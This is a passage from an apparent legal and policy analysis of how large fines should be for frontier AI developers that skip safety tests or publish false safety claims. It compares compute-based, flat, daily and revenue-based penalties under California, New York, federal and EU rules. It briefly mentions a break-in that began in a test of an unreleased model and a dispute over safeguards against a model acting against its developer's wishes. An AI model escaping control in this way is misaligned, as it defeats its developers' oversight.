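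However, a company that has spent $1 billion on a training run no longer has that money. If the model fails commercially, the company may be unable to pay a fine of even a modest percentage of the training cost. A high compute cost shows that investors once trusted the company with a large sum, which makes it likely, but not certain, that the company can pay.

Fines based on compute cost also work for models that a developer never sells. A company could use its best model only to write its own software or do its own research, so no revenue could be attributed to it. SB 1047's duties extended to such uses because they applied whenever a developer used a covered model for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. The original RAISE Act also counted a developer's own use as deployment, with exceptions for training, development and evaluation. For these models, compute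 cost may be the best measure of size, since the developer must use the chips even if nobody buys the result.

Finally, compute cost is difficult to move between subsidiaries. A corporate group can record a model's income in one subsidiary and its expenses in another, and can set the prices they charge each other. But a training run uses the same number of chip-hours whichever subsidiary owns the chips, and valuing those hours at market prices keeps internal charges out of the calculation.

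The group could still put the model in a subsidiary with no money. Both SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act let a court make the whole group pay, but only if the companies had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit or avoid liability, and that structure would otherwise prevent the state from recovering the money. A group that could show an ordinary business reason for its structure might avoid having to pay as a whole. Both bills also voided any contract that shifted the developer's liability to its users.

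### Weaknesses of the formula

The developer often knows more about its compute cost than anyone else, and both bills relied on its own assessment to some extent. In SB 1047, the phrase "as reasonably assessed by the developer" appeared in the definition of a covered model but not in the fine clause, so a court setting a fine could have reached its own figure. The greater risk was that the developer would avoid being covered by the bill at all. If one reasonable price put a training run at $110 million and another put it at $95 million, the developer had an incentive to choose the lower figure, which fell below the bill's $100 million threshold.

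New York's original formula gave the developer more influence over the fine, because the percentage applied to the total that the developer reported. The bill forbade developers to knowingly make false statements in the documents it required, but a developer could still have chosen the lowest defensible price for its computing. Lowering its total from $5 billion to $3 billion would have cut its maximum fine for a first violation by $100 million. An outside auditor could check chip-hours against billing records fairly easily, so this weakness seems the easiest to fix.

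A larger problem is that the final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on research computing, about a tenth at OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu estimated the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The estimates are uncertain and cover only three companies, but in each case most of the money went on experiments and other work that a fine based on the final run would probably miss.

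The earlier June version of SB 1047 might have captured more of this. It set the fine at 10% or 30% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. "Developing" could have included the experiments that led to the model, as well as payments for data. If the hypothetical developer had spent $10 billion on research computing to produce its $1 billion run, the maximum fine for a first violation might have been $1 billion instead of $100 million. At a 25% chance of punishment, the expected fine would still have been $250 million. The broader wording would also have led to disputes about which experiments belonged to which model.

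Excluding labour also left out a large share of development costs. Epoch AI estimated that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing several earlier frontier models, energy for only 2–6%, and hardware for most of the rest. A legislature that wants to count everything a company spends on a model would have to include salaries, which are even harder than experiments to divide among models.

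The gap between training costs and company size also seems to be widening. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to track the estimated cost of the most expensive training run to date, which had risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023 and was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars in July 2026. These figures are based on hardware and energy costs, so estimates based on cloud prices might be higher. On this evidence, the maximum fine for a first violation under SB 1047 would have been tens of millions of dollars for the largest known runs, well below the $100 million in the hypothetical case.

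Total spending has grown much faster. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, roughly 90 times as much. These figures include the cost of running models for customers, and Anthropic was a small company in 2023. But OpenAI's compute spending has also been growing about threefold a year, or 27-fold over three years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion. Over the same period, a fine based on the largest training run would have come to matter much less to these companies, even though it grew in dollars.

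A fine set as a percentage of all compute spending would keep pace better with the gain from skipping a test. With a 25% chance of punishment, a fine of 4% of a $40 billion annual compute bill would cost $400 million on average, equal to the gain from the skipped test. However, the fine would no longer be closely tied to training, because part of the bill pays for answering customers' questions. It would also rise with the popularity of a developer's products, much as a fine based on revenue does.

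The maximum fine would depend on which spending counts as training compute, and company accounts do not separate it neatly. Epoch AI, citing reporting by The Information, puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion went on training models. If a court applied New York's original formula to the full $4.1 billion, the maximum for a first violation would be $205 million. If only a tenth of that went on final training runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, and the court counted only those runs, the maximum would be about $20 million. The original text referred to compute "used to train" the developer's frontier models, which probably favours the lower figure but does not clearly exclude experiments.

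Fines based on computing cost also shrink as training becomes more efficient. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that computing costs are falling steeply as chips and software improve. If the cost of training a model of a given ability halved every year, a model that cost $1 billion in the first year would cost $125 million three years later. The maximum fine for a first violation would drop from $100 million to $12.5 million, although the model would be no less dangerous. After a fourth year, the model would cost $62.5 million, and SB 1047 would no longer cover it. The Assembly committee noted that a state agency could update the number of operations in the definition, but only the Legislature could lower the $100 million threshold.

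Falling computing costs would benefit the leading developers less than companies a few years behind them. According to Axios, total spending keeps climbing because use is growing faster than costs are falling. If the leading developers put their savings into larger training runs, fines for their newest models might not shrink. Fines would fall for companies that spend much less to reproduce the abilities of last year's models.

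Distillation makes reproduction even cheaper. A developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, giving it similar abilities with much less computing. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for this purpose. MiniMax spent only $141 million on research computing in the year they studied, and their 22.6% estimate implies that about $32 million of that went on final training runs for all its models. None of those models could have cost the $100 million that SB 1047 required for a newly trained model, so its percentage-based fines would never have applied to them.

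New York's original bill covered any model that a developer distilled from a frontier model, however little the distillation cost. Since the fine depended on the developer's total spending, a large developer could not reduce it by distilling one of its models. But most of the bill's rules applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models, so a small company that distilled someone else's model would still have been exempt from them. The final version that the legislature passed in 2025 covered a distilled model only if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million, according to the New York State Senate.

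The most serious weakness of these fines is that computing cost doesn't measure the harm a violation does or what the developer gains from it. For example, one developer might spend $2 billion on computing power to train a model and carelessly leave out a minor precaution, causing $50,000 of damage to a customer's property. Another might spend $150 million and skip the only test that would have revealed that its model could help make biological weapons. Under SB 1047, the maximum fine for a first violation would be $200 million for the first developer and $15 million for the second. A court could choose a smaller fine for the first developer, but it could not fine the second more than $15 million.

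Safety work can raise the maximum fine, because the formula is based on how much computing the developer bought rather than how carefully it behaved. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests takes computing power, so $50 million of extra safety training would have raised the maximum by $5 million. The expected cost is too small to discourage such training in practice, since the developer pays only if it breaks the rules and the state catches it.

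Compute cost would be more useful as a minimum than as a maximum. A statute could set the fine at the developer's gain or the harm, adjusted for the chance of punishment, and use a share of compute cost to guarantee a substantial penalty when neither could be estimated well. SB 1047 made a share of compute cost the maximum. Even if sales records showed that a developer had gained $400 million, a court could not have set a fine above that limit.

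### The veto and the return to fixed amounts

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) described the main issue as whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model or on the system's actual risks. He complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He was objecting to the bill's coverage and did not mention the percentage fine, but his objections apply at least as strongly to it. If compute cost is a poor guide to which models are dangerous, it is also a poor guide to how large the fine for a dangerous violation should be.

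Newsom wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", but did not suggest how large the penalties should be or what they should depend on. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found this hard to reconcile with the veto, since the bill would mainly have made developers of $100 million models adopt, publish and follow safety protocols.

The bill's supporters mostly defended its duties rather than the size of the fine. The Assembly committee described the requirements as "not onerous" because they affected only very expensive models and resembled what developers already said they did. According to the committee's June analysis, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had agreed to keep working on the enforcement provisions. The fine clause changed before the final vote. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Nathan Calvin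 of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, called the veto a dangerous gamble with public safety but did not discuss the penalties.

The bill's opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. Liability was one of the main points of dispute. According to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025), the bill would have created new liability for developers whose models caused or materially enabled critical harm, which could have greatly increased their legal risk.

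Phillips-Robins and Singer say that legislators in several states then emphasized transparency more and liability less, partly in response to this controversy. That may explain why the percentage fine disappeared. A fine of hundreds of millions of dollars is easier to justify for a violation that endangers the public than for a missing document, and the newer bills were largely about documents. Fixed amounts are also simpler. When New York's legislators replaced the percentages, they removed the requirement that developers calculate and report their total compute cost each year, which the state and developers could have disputed.

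The fixed amounts did not satisfy the industry either. The Computer & Communications Industry Association complained that New York's maximums of $10 million and $30 million were significantly heavier than California's $1 million under SB 53. In 2026 New York cut its maximums to $1 million and $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the amendment as bringing the state closer to SB 53.

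According to the New York State Senate's text, the same amendment dropped the $100 million compute cost from the definition of a frontier model and kept only the number of operations. Developers therefore no longer have to calculate the cost of a training run to find out whether a model qualifies. To return to a percentage fine, New York would have to define compute cost again and decide who checks the developer's figures.

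## Fines set by flat cap, by day or by worldwide revenue

California and New York both cap the fines in their frontier AI laws at fixed amounts. Bills in Congress would fine a developer for each day a violation lasts, and the European Union sets its maximum fine as a share of worldwide revenue. The developer in the hypothetical case earns $20 billion a year, gains $400 million by skipping a test and then falsely reports that it ran the test. It would pay very different amounts under these three designs.

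### Flat caps

California's SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The hypothetical developer earns that much about every 26 minutes. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators cut it in a round of amendments that also exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

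The total depends on how a court counts violations, which the act does not specify. Under *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), departing from a safety framework and making a prohibited false statement are separate grounds for a penalty, so the developer would probably owe up to $2 million. The attorney general might add a third violation by arguing that a false report is not a "compliant document". With a 25% chance of punishment, the total would have to exceed $1.6 billion to deter the developer, which would take more than 1,600 violations.

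California courts have counted far more violations than that under other laws. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties, or $1,250 for each of about 242,000 deceptive communications. A court could similarly treat each new publication of the false safety claim as a violation of SB 53, whether it appeared in a report, on a website or in a letter to a customer. But the act penalises a developer that "makes a statement", which suggests counting statements rather than readers, and fifty statements would add only $50 million.

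The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same kinds of violation, with a maximum of $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. If the false report counts as a later violation, the developer owes up to $4 million in total. The act doesn't specify whether a "subsequent" violation must follow an earlier court ruling. If it must, the total might be only $2 million. New York also requires large developers to file a statement of who owns and runs them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the penalty for failing to file at $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed.

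Illinois's SB 315 follows the same general approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The attorney general in each state can seek civil penalties.

A fine at a flat cap takes the largest share of revenue from the smallest company the law covers. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just over California's $500 million revenue threshold, and 0.005% for the hypothetical developer.

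### Daily fines

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill caps fines for breaking its transparency and reporting rules at $1 million per violation, and counts each day a violation continues as a separate violation. Their June discussion draft had also proposed fines of up to $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

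Suppose the developer runs the missing test six weeks late and corrects its report the same day. The two violations, the skipped test and the false report, have each lasted 42 days, so the maximum fine is $84 million. That is 42 times California's maximum but only about a fifth of the developer's gain. The developer earns about $9.5 million for each day of early release, and the violations cost it at most $2 million a day. It would lose money by stopping to run the test, even if it were certain to pay the full fine.

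Daily fines work better against a violation that brings little continuing benefit, such as refusing to hand over a document. The developer can end the violation at any time, and each day it waits adds to the fine. Daily fines also grow while a violation stays hidden, which partly makes up for a low chance of detection. If both violations lasted two years, the maximum fine would be $1.46 billion. At a 25% chance of punishment, the expected fine would be $365 million, nearly as much as the gain.

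This calculation depends on the assumption that a false report remains a violation for as long as it stays on the developer's website. A court might instead decide that the developer broke the rule once, on the day it published the report. The maximum fine for the report would then be $1 million, however long the developer left it uncorrected.

A fine that grows with time also discourages developers from reporting their own violations. A developer that came forward after a year could face a fine of as much as $730 million, compared with $14 million after the first week. The reduction that Arlen and Kraakman recommend for companies that report themselves would matter more here than under a flat cap. A statute could, for example, stop adding daily fines once the developer discloses the violation and begins to fix it.

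The FRONTIER Act sets a higher fine for defying an emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer that disobeyed would owe up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Wilful violations would also be crimes. The government would easily notice a company that kept selling a suspended model, so the chance of punishment should be close to 100%. In the hypothetical case, the maximum fine of $10 million slightly exceeds the $9.5 million a day that the new model brings in. But if the order covered a model that earned all of the developer's $20 billion, the fine would be less than a fifth of its daily sales.

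Another bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would double these amounts. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

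The FRONTIER Act would cover such a break-in better than the state laws do, because it would require a report on any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody is injured. The developer would have to report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe the incident had happened. If it reported ten days late, it could be fined up to $10 million.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed daily fines in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers would have to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before releasing them. The bill sets the fine for violations at no less than $1 million a day, so a court could order a larger developer to pay more.

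Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act relies more on prior approval than on punishment. It would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). A developer would then gain nothing by skipping a test if the reviewers noticed it was missing. It would still have a reason to lie to them, so the act would need a penalty large enough to deter false applications.

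Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act expands incident reporting and adds disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). These additions give the government more ways to discover a violation, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards, and a developer would still write its own safety framework.

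New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would also impose daily fines, of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. If the false report counted as a later violation, the hypothetical developer would owe up to $168 million after six weeks, or 42 times the current maximum.

### Shares of worldwide revenue

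Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's total worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a provider for withholding documents, giving misleading answers to a formal request for information, or refusing access to a model for evaluation. The duties on these providers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026.

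For the hypothetical developer, 3% of revenue is $600 million. This is the only maximum among the enacted laws that exceeds the $400 million gain, and it would deter the developer if the chance of punishment were above two-thirds. At a 25% chance, the expected fine is $150 million, and the maximum would have to exceed 8% of revenue to deter the developer.

The number of violations matters less under Article 101 than under the American laws. The Commission sets one amount after considering the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, so it can treat the skipped test and the false report as parts of the same episode. It must also keep the fine proportionate, and may well set it far below 3%.

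Revenue can still be a poor guide to what a developer gained. In a fast-growing company, last year's revenue may be much lower than this year's. If the developer's revenue had tripled to $20 billion, the Commission would apply the 3% to last year's revenue of about $6.7 billion, and the maximum fine would be $200 million. If the developer instead belonged to a conglomerate with $400 billion in revenue, and the Commission counted the whole group's revenue, the same skipped test could bring a fine of up to $12 billion, although most of that revenue had nothing to do with AI.

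Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes a similar design for the United States, with civil penalties that increase with repeated violations and with global annual revenue, but it gives no rate. The framework would cover a developer that uses more than 10^25 operations to train a model, provided that its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly research and development budget for AI exceeds $1 billion. A developer with no revenue could therefore be covered because of its spending, but a fine set as a percentage of its revenue would be zero. Article 101 avoids this problem with its €15 million alternative.

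Anthropic later pitched a draft bill, the AEGIS Act, to members of Congress. *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report published by CNA, describes a bill that provides for independent evaluations and lets the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model, but the report mentions no fines. Anthropic told Reuters that the draft represents the proposals in its June framework. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

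A daily fine can also be set as a share of revenue. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a commentary on the June discussion draft, points out that a full year of $1 million daily fines would cost a company earning $30 billion about 1% of its revenue. It suggests charging 0.1% of annual revenue per day instead, whenever that exceeds $1 million. The hypothetical developer would then owe up to $20 million a day for each violation, or $1.68 billion for two violations lasting six weeks. That is just above the $1.6 billion needed to deter it if the chance of punishment is 25%.

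### Large developers, small ones and those without revenue

The next table gives the maximum fines for three developers that all skip a test, release the model and publish a false report. One earns $20 billion a year, another $100 million, and the third is funded by investors and gives its model away. Each has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and spent more than $1 billion on AI development in three years. The skipped test and the false report count as two violations, and each lasts 42 days.

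| Rule | Revenue of $20 billion | Revenue of $100 million | No revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $2 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| RAISE Act | $4 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (proposed) | $168 million | $168 million | $168 million |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced (proposed) | $84 million | $84 million | $42 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | $600 million | €15 million | €15 million |

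The FRONTIER Act narrows the revenue gap in the state laws but does not close it. A developer must write and follow a safety framework only if it had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. The developer without revenue could therefore skip the test without penalty. It would still owe up to $1 million a day for knowingly publishing a false report, because that rule applies to every frontier developer.

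A daily fine that barely affects the largest company could close the smaller one. For the developer that earns $100 million, $84 million is most of a year's revenue. These are maximum amounts, and a court would probably take a small company's finances into account. But a developer with $1 billion from investors can do as much damage as one with $1 billion from customers, so exempting it altogether makes little sense.

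No authority appears to have fined a frontier developer under any of these laws by early December 2026. California's act has been in force only since January, the Commission could not impose fines until August, and enforcement in New York begins in January 2027. The federal proposals are still bills. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the safety incidents it has reviewed. The summaries will not name developers, but they should give the public a better idea of how often safety incidents occur.

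### Constitutional limits on American fines

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits excessive fines. The leading case, *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), concerned a man who tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The money was lawful and meant to repay a debt, but the government sought to keep all of it. The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that a fine is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offence. Taking the full amount failed that test because the man's only crime was failing to report the cash, which deprived the government only of information.

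A developer facing a very large fine for a missing test would probably compare itself to Bajakajian, since it too withheld information and nobody was hurt. The state could answer that Bajakajian gained nothing by withholding it, whereas the developer earned $400 million and concealed a possible danger to many people. The state seems to have the stronger argument for a fine near $400 million, but this is less certain for a fine of $1.6 billion. The extra $1.2 billion is added because most offenders are not caught, and a court might object to punishing one developer more severely for that reason.

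The courts have not settled how the clause applies to a daily fine on a company, and the US Supreme Court has not decided whether it protects companies. In *Colorado Department of Labor and Employment v. Dami Hospitality* (2019), a motel had gone years without compulsory insurance for its workers, and its daily fines had added up to $841,200. Colorado's Supreme Court held that the clause protects companies and that courts should judge each day's fine separately instead of the total. Under that approach, a developer would have to show that $1 million is excessive for one day of concealment.

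Some courts also consider what the company can afford. In the Johnson & Johnson case, the California appeals court noted that the penalty was less than half a percent of the company's net worth and rejected the company's claim that it was excessive. This gives a revenue-based fine some protection against such challenges, since it rises and falls with the company's means. A fixed daily fine is more vulnerable when it falls on a small developer.

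The Seventh Amendment also limits who can decide on a fine. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that he had a right to a jury, because the charge resembled an ordinary fraud claim, which juries have traditionally heard, and the penalty was meant to punish.

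For the same reason, a federal agency that wanted to fine a developer for lying about a safety test would probably have to go to court. The FRONTIER Act already requires the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general to sue to collect its fines. A jury would decide whether the developer broke the law, although the judge could still set the amount under *Tull v. United States* (1987). Trials are slow and their outcomes uncertain, so the government may settle for less than the maximum.

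The right to a jury applies less clearly to a fine for failing to file a document, because that doesn't resemble fraud. The Seventh Amendment also doesn't bind state governments, so New York's regulator can impose its $1,000 daily penalty after its own hearing without breaching it. The European Commission faces no equivalent rule. It decides on fines itself, and the developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase them.

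### Preemption of state frontier laws

Congress could eliminate the fines in California, New York and Illinois by passing a federal law that overrides the state ones, which lawyers call preemption. The June discussion draft, described in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), would have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models, for a period of three years. The FRONTIER Act as introduced was narrower but had no time limit. It would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws the act was meant to replace.

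This would have replaced the hypothetical developer's maximum fines of $2 million in California and $4 million in New York with a federal maximum of $84 million. State attorneys general could also have enforced the federal rules, but their cases would have had to wait if the US attorney general sued over the same violations.

The bigger effect would have been on what states could do next. RAISE Act 2.0 and many of the recommendations that Governor Newsom released on 18 November would be hard to reconcile with the original bill. The recommendations include state safety standards, compulsory independent testing and a power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)).

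Trahan has since revised her bill, which, according to its summary, would now preempt only weaker state laws and keep more protective ones. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, none of the three leading bills in Congress now preempts stronger state laws. If one of them passed, a developer could owe both federal and state fines for the same false report, although at present the state fines would add little.

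Anthropic's position has been less clear. Its June framework opposed preemption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the framework, and even then would have limited preemption to specific subjects such as testing for catastrophic risk. The draft bill it proposed in October would override certain state laws, including California's. The two positions are consistent only if the draft is as strong as the framework. If the draft has no revenue-based penalties, it is weaker in at least that respect.

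### The case for modest, uniform fines

Developers and their allies argue mainly for uniform rules. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would write recent and pending state laws into national law, an approach it calls "reverse federalism" (Khan 2026, in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat who co-sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, praised the act for replacing a fifty-state patchwork with uniform standards (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Dean Ball argues in a draft statute that a patchwork is particularly hard on startups and open-source projects, which have fewer lawyers to keep track of differing state rules.

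The burden on startups is a weak objection to the current state laws, because the fines in those laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. New York has copied most of California's definitions, but the two states already have different deadlines for reporting an incident, 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Such differences would multiply if twenty states passed their own versions.

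A better argument for keeping fines modest while developers write their own safety frameworks is that large fines would discourage ambitious promises. If breaking a promise could cost $600 million, a developer's lawyers would advise it to promise as little as possible. A developer that commits to ten demanding tests and misses one would owe a fine, while a competitor that commits to two easy tests and runs both would owe nothing. If fines are small, public embarrassment may still give developers some reason to keep their promises.

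In September, safety groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen urged Senate leaders to let the government, rather than developers, set binding standards and to require independent audits. They also asked Congress to leave states free to go further. Their letter doesn't propose an amount for fines, but under binding standards a larger fine would no longer encourage developers to promise less.

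The industry also disagrees about whether fines should be modest. Anthropic supported SB 53, with its $1 million maximum, in 2025, but by June 2026 it argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone was no longer enough and that penalties should depend on global revenue. Congress could also make fines uniform without making them small, by adopting the EU's 3% for the whole country.

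The audits that safety groups want would make a large fine a much stronger deterrent but would barely strengthen a small one. If audits raised the chance of punishment from 25% to 75%, the expected fine at the EU's maximum would rise from $150 million to $450 million, enough to deter the hypothetical developer. Under SB 53, the expected fine would rise from $500,000 to $1.5 million.

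## What counts as a false safety claim

The hypothetical developer claims to have run a test that it skipped, and its own records would show that the claim is false. Most safety claims are harder to judge. When a developer says that its model is "safe", that it followed its safety framework, or that a catastrophe is unlikely, a court has to determine what the claim means before deciding whether it is false.

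### The elements of a false claim

Someone who accuses a developer of making a false safety claim has to prove up to five things. The developer must have said something, or left out something it should have said. The resulting claim must be false or misleading, and important enough to influence its intended audience. Depending on the law, the accuser may also have to prove that the developer knew the claim was false and that somebody relied on it.

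Lawyers call an important falsehood "material". If a report says a test took place on 3 March when it took place on 5 March, the mistake is normally trivial, but it is material if the developer released the model on 4 March, because it hides that the release came before the test.

Materiality also depends on the audience. A shop that wants a chatbot to answer customers' emails may not care whether the developer tested the model's knowledge of viruses, but a health ministry would. SB 53 bans "materially" false statements without saying to whom they must matter. A legislative finding in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) refers to giving "the government and the public" accurate information, so a court would probably consider more than what matters to paying customers.

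Reliance matters mainly in private lawsuits, since a public authority usually doesn't have to prove it. A person who sues for fraud must show that they acted on the false statement and lost something as a result. Few people could show this about a developer's safety report, because most of its readers are researchers and journalists who lose no money by believing it.

| Rule | Statements covered | Must the falsehood be material? | What the developer must have known | Is reliance necessary? |
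|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Any statement about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it; for large developers, also about following their framework | Yes | Nothing, but reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt | No |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced (proposed) | The report published with a new model | No | That the statement was inaccurate or gave a false impression | No |
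| Federal Trade Commission Act | Claims likely to mislead consumers | Yes | Nothing | No |
| Fraud (private claim for damages) | Statements meant to influence the claimant | Yes | That the statement was false, or might well be | Yes |

### Civil bans on false statements

SB 53's exception covers a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so the standard is in effect negligence, and an honest but careless developer can still be liable. Suppose an engineer mistakenly recorded a safety test as done, and the chief executive believed that it had taken place when the company reported it. The company acted in good faith, but its statement was reasonable only if it had a sensible way of checking that tests had been done.

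New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, prohibited only false statements that a developer made knowingly, which would probably have excused the company in this example. The amendment published by the New York State Senate removed the word "knowingly" and adopted California's ban and exception almost verbatim.

To penalize a false safety claim, a state still has to find out that the claim is false. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators removed the bill's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and its whistleblower protections for contractors. Developers often hire outside specialists to test their models, and these contractors may be the first to notice that a published result is wrong.

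The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives has a narrower ban, which covers only the transparency report that accompanies a new or substantially changed model. It would not apply to a false blog post. The developer must also have known that the statement was inaccurate or misleading. The bill exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, but this adds little because a statement the developer knew was false would rarely qualify.

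The same bill would require the largest developers to hire a government-licensed verifier to assess their safety measures. A verifier must not knowingly misrepresent or omit anything material in its reports. This part of the bill fines only developers, so a dishonest verifier would mainly risk losing its licence. A developer could be fined for a material misrepresentation in its formal response to the verifier's findings, even without proof that it knew the response was misleading. If the verifier later concludes that the response has become inaccurate, it must report this within seven days. SB 53 has no comparable way of correcting a statement that was true when the developer made it.

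The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices by almost any business, including frontier developers whose revenue is too low for the state penalties to apply. In a 1983 policy statement, the FTC defined deception as a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. The company need not have intended to deceive, and the FTC presumes that claims about safety are material. An advertiser must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and if it says that tests prove something, it must have those tests.

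The FTC has already applied these rules to smaller AI companies. In 2025 it accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when the detector was only 53% accurate on general text in independent testing. It also alleged that Workado had built the detector to work only on academic writing. A frontier developer could make the same mistake by testing a model's refusals only in English and claiming that the results hold for all languages.

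The FTC Act is less useful against false claims about catastrophic risk. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away one of its main ways of recovering consumers' money. The FTC also has to show that the claim would matter to consumers, which is easier for claims about a chatbot's effect on teenagers than for claims about its ability to help design a pathogen.

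### Facts about tests and incidents

A claim that a developer ran a test, got a certain result or had no serious incidents is the easiest kind to check, because logs and emails can show whether it is true. But a true result can still mislead if the developer ran the test ten times and published only the best result, or tested a model in March, retrained it in April and released it with the March results.

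The statement "We know of no serious incidents" may be literally true even if the company never looked for any. It can still mislead if readers assume that someone checked, as most readers of a formal safety report would.

### Claims to have followed a framework

When a developer says that it complied with its safety framework, people may agree on the facts but dispute what the framework requires. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level against the model acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

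OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined strong hacking ability with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it did not believe this model had shown. It told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53. California had not announced a penalty over the complaint by early December.

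The good-faith exception applies to what a developer says about its compliance, but not to its separate duty to follow the framework. A court could find that OpenAI's reading was reasonable enough to make its statements lawful, but still wrong, and that the release therefore violated the framework.

Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. Applying the same principle to safety frameworks would give developers a reason to write them clearly. Otherwise, a vague promise is safer for the developer than a precise one, because the developer can choose its meaning later.

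### Opinions and forecasts

The statement "We believe the risk of a catastrophe is low" is an opinion, and a later catastrophe would not by itself make it false. If a developer estimates the chance of an accident at 1 in 1,000 and the accident happens, the estimate may still have been sound.

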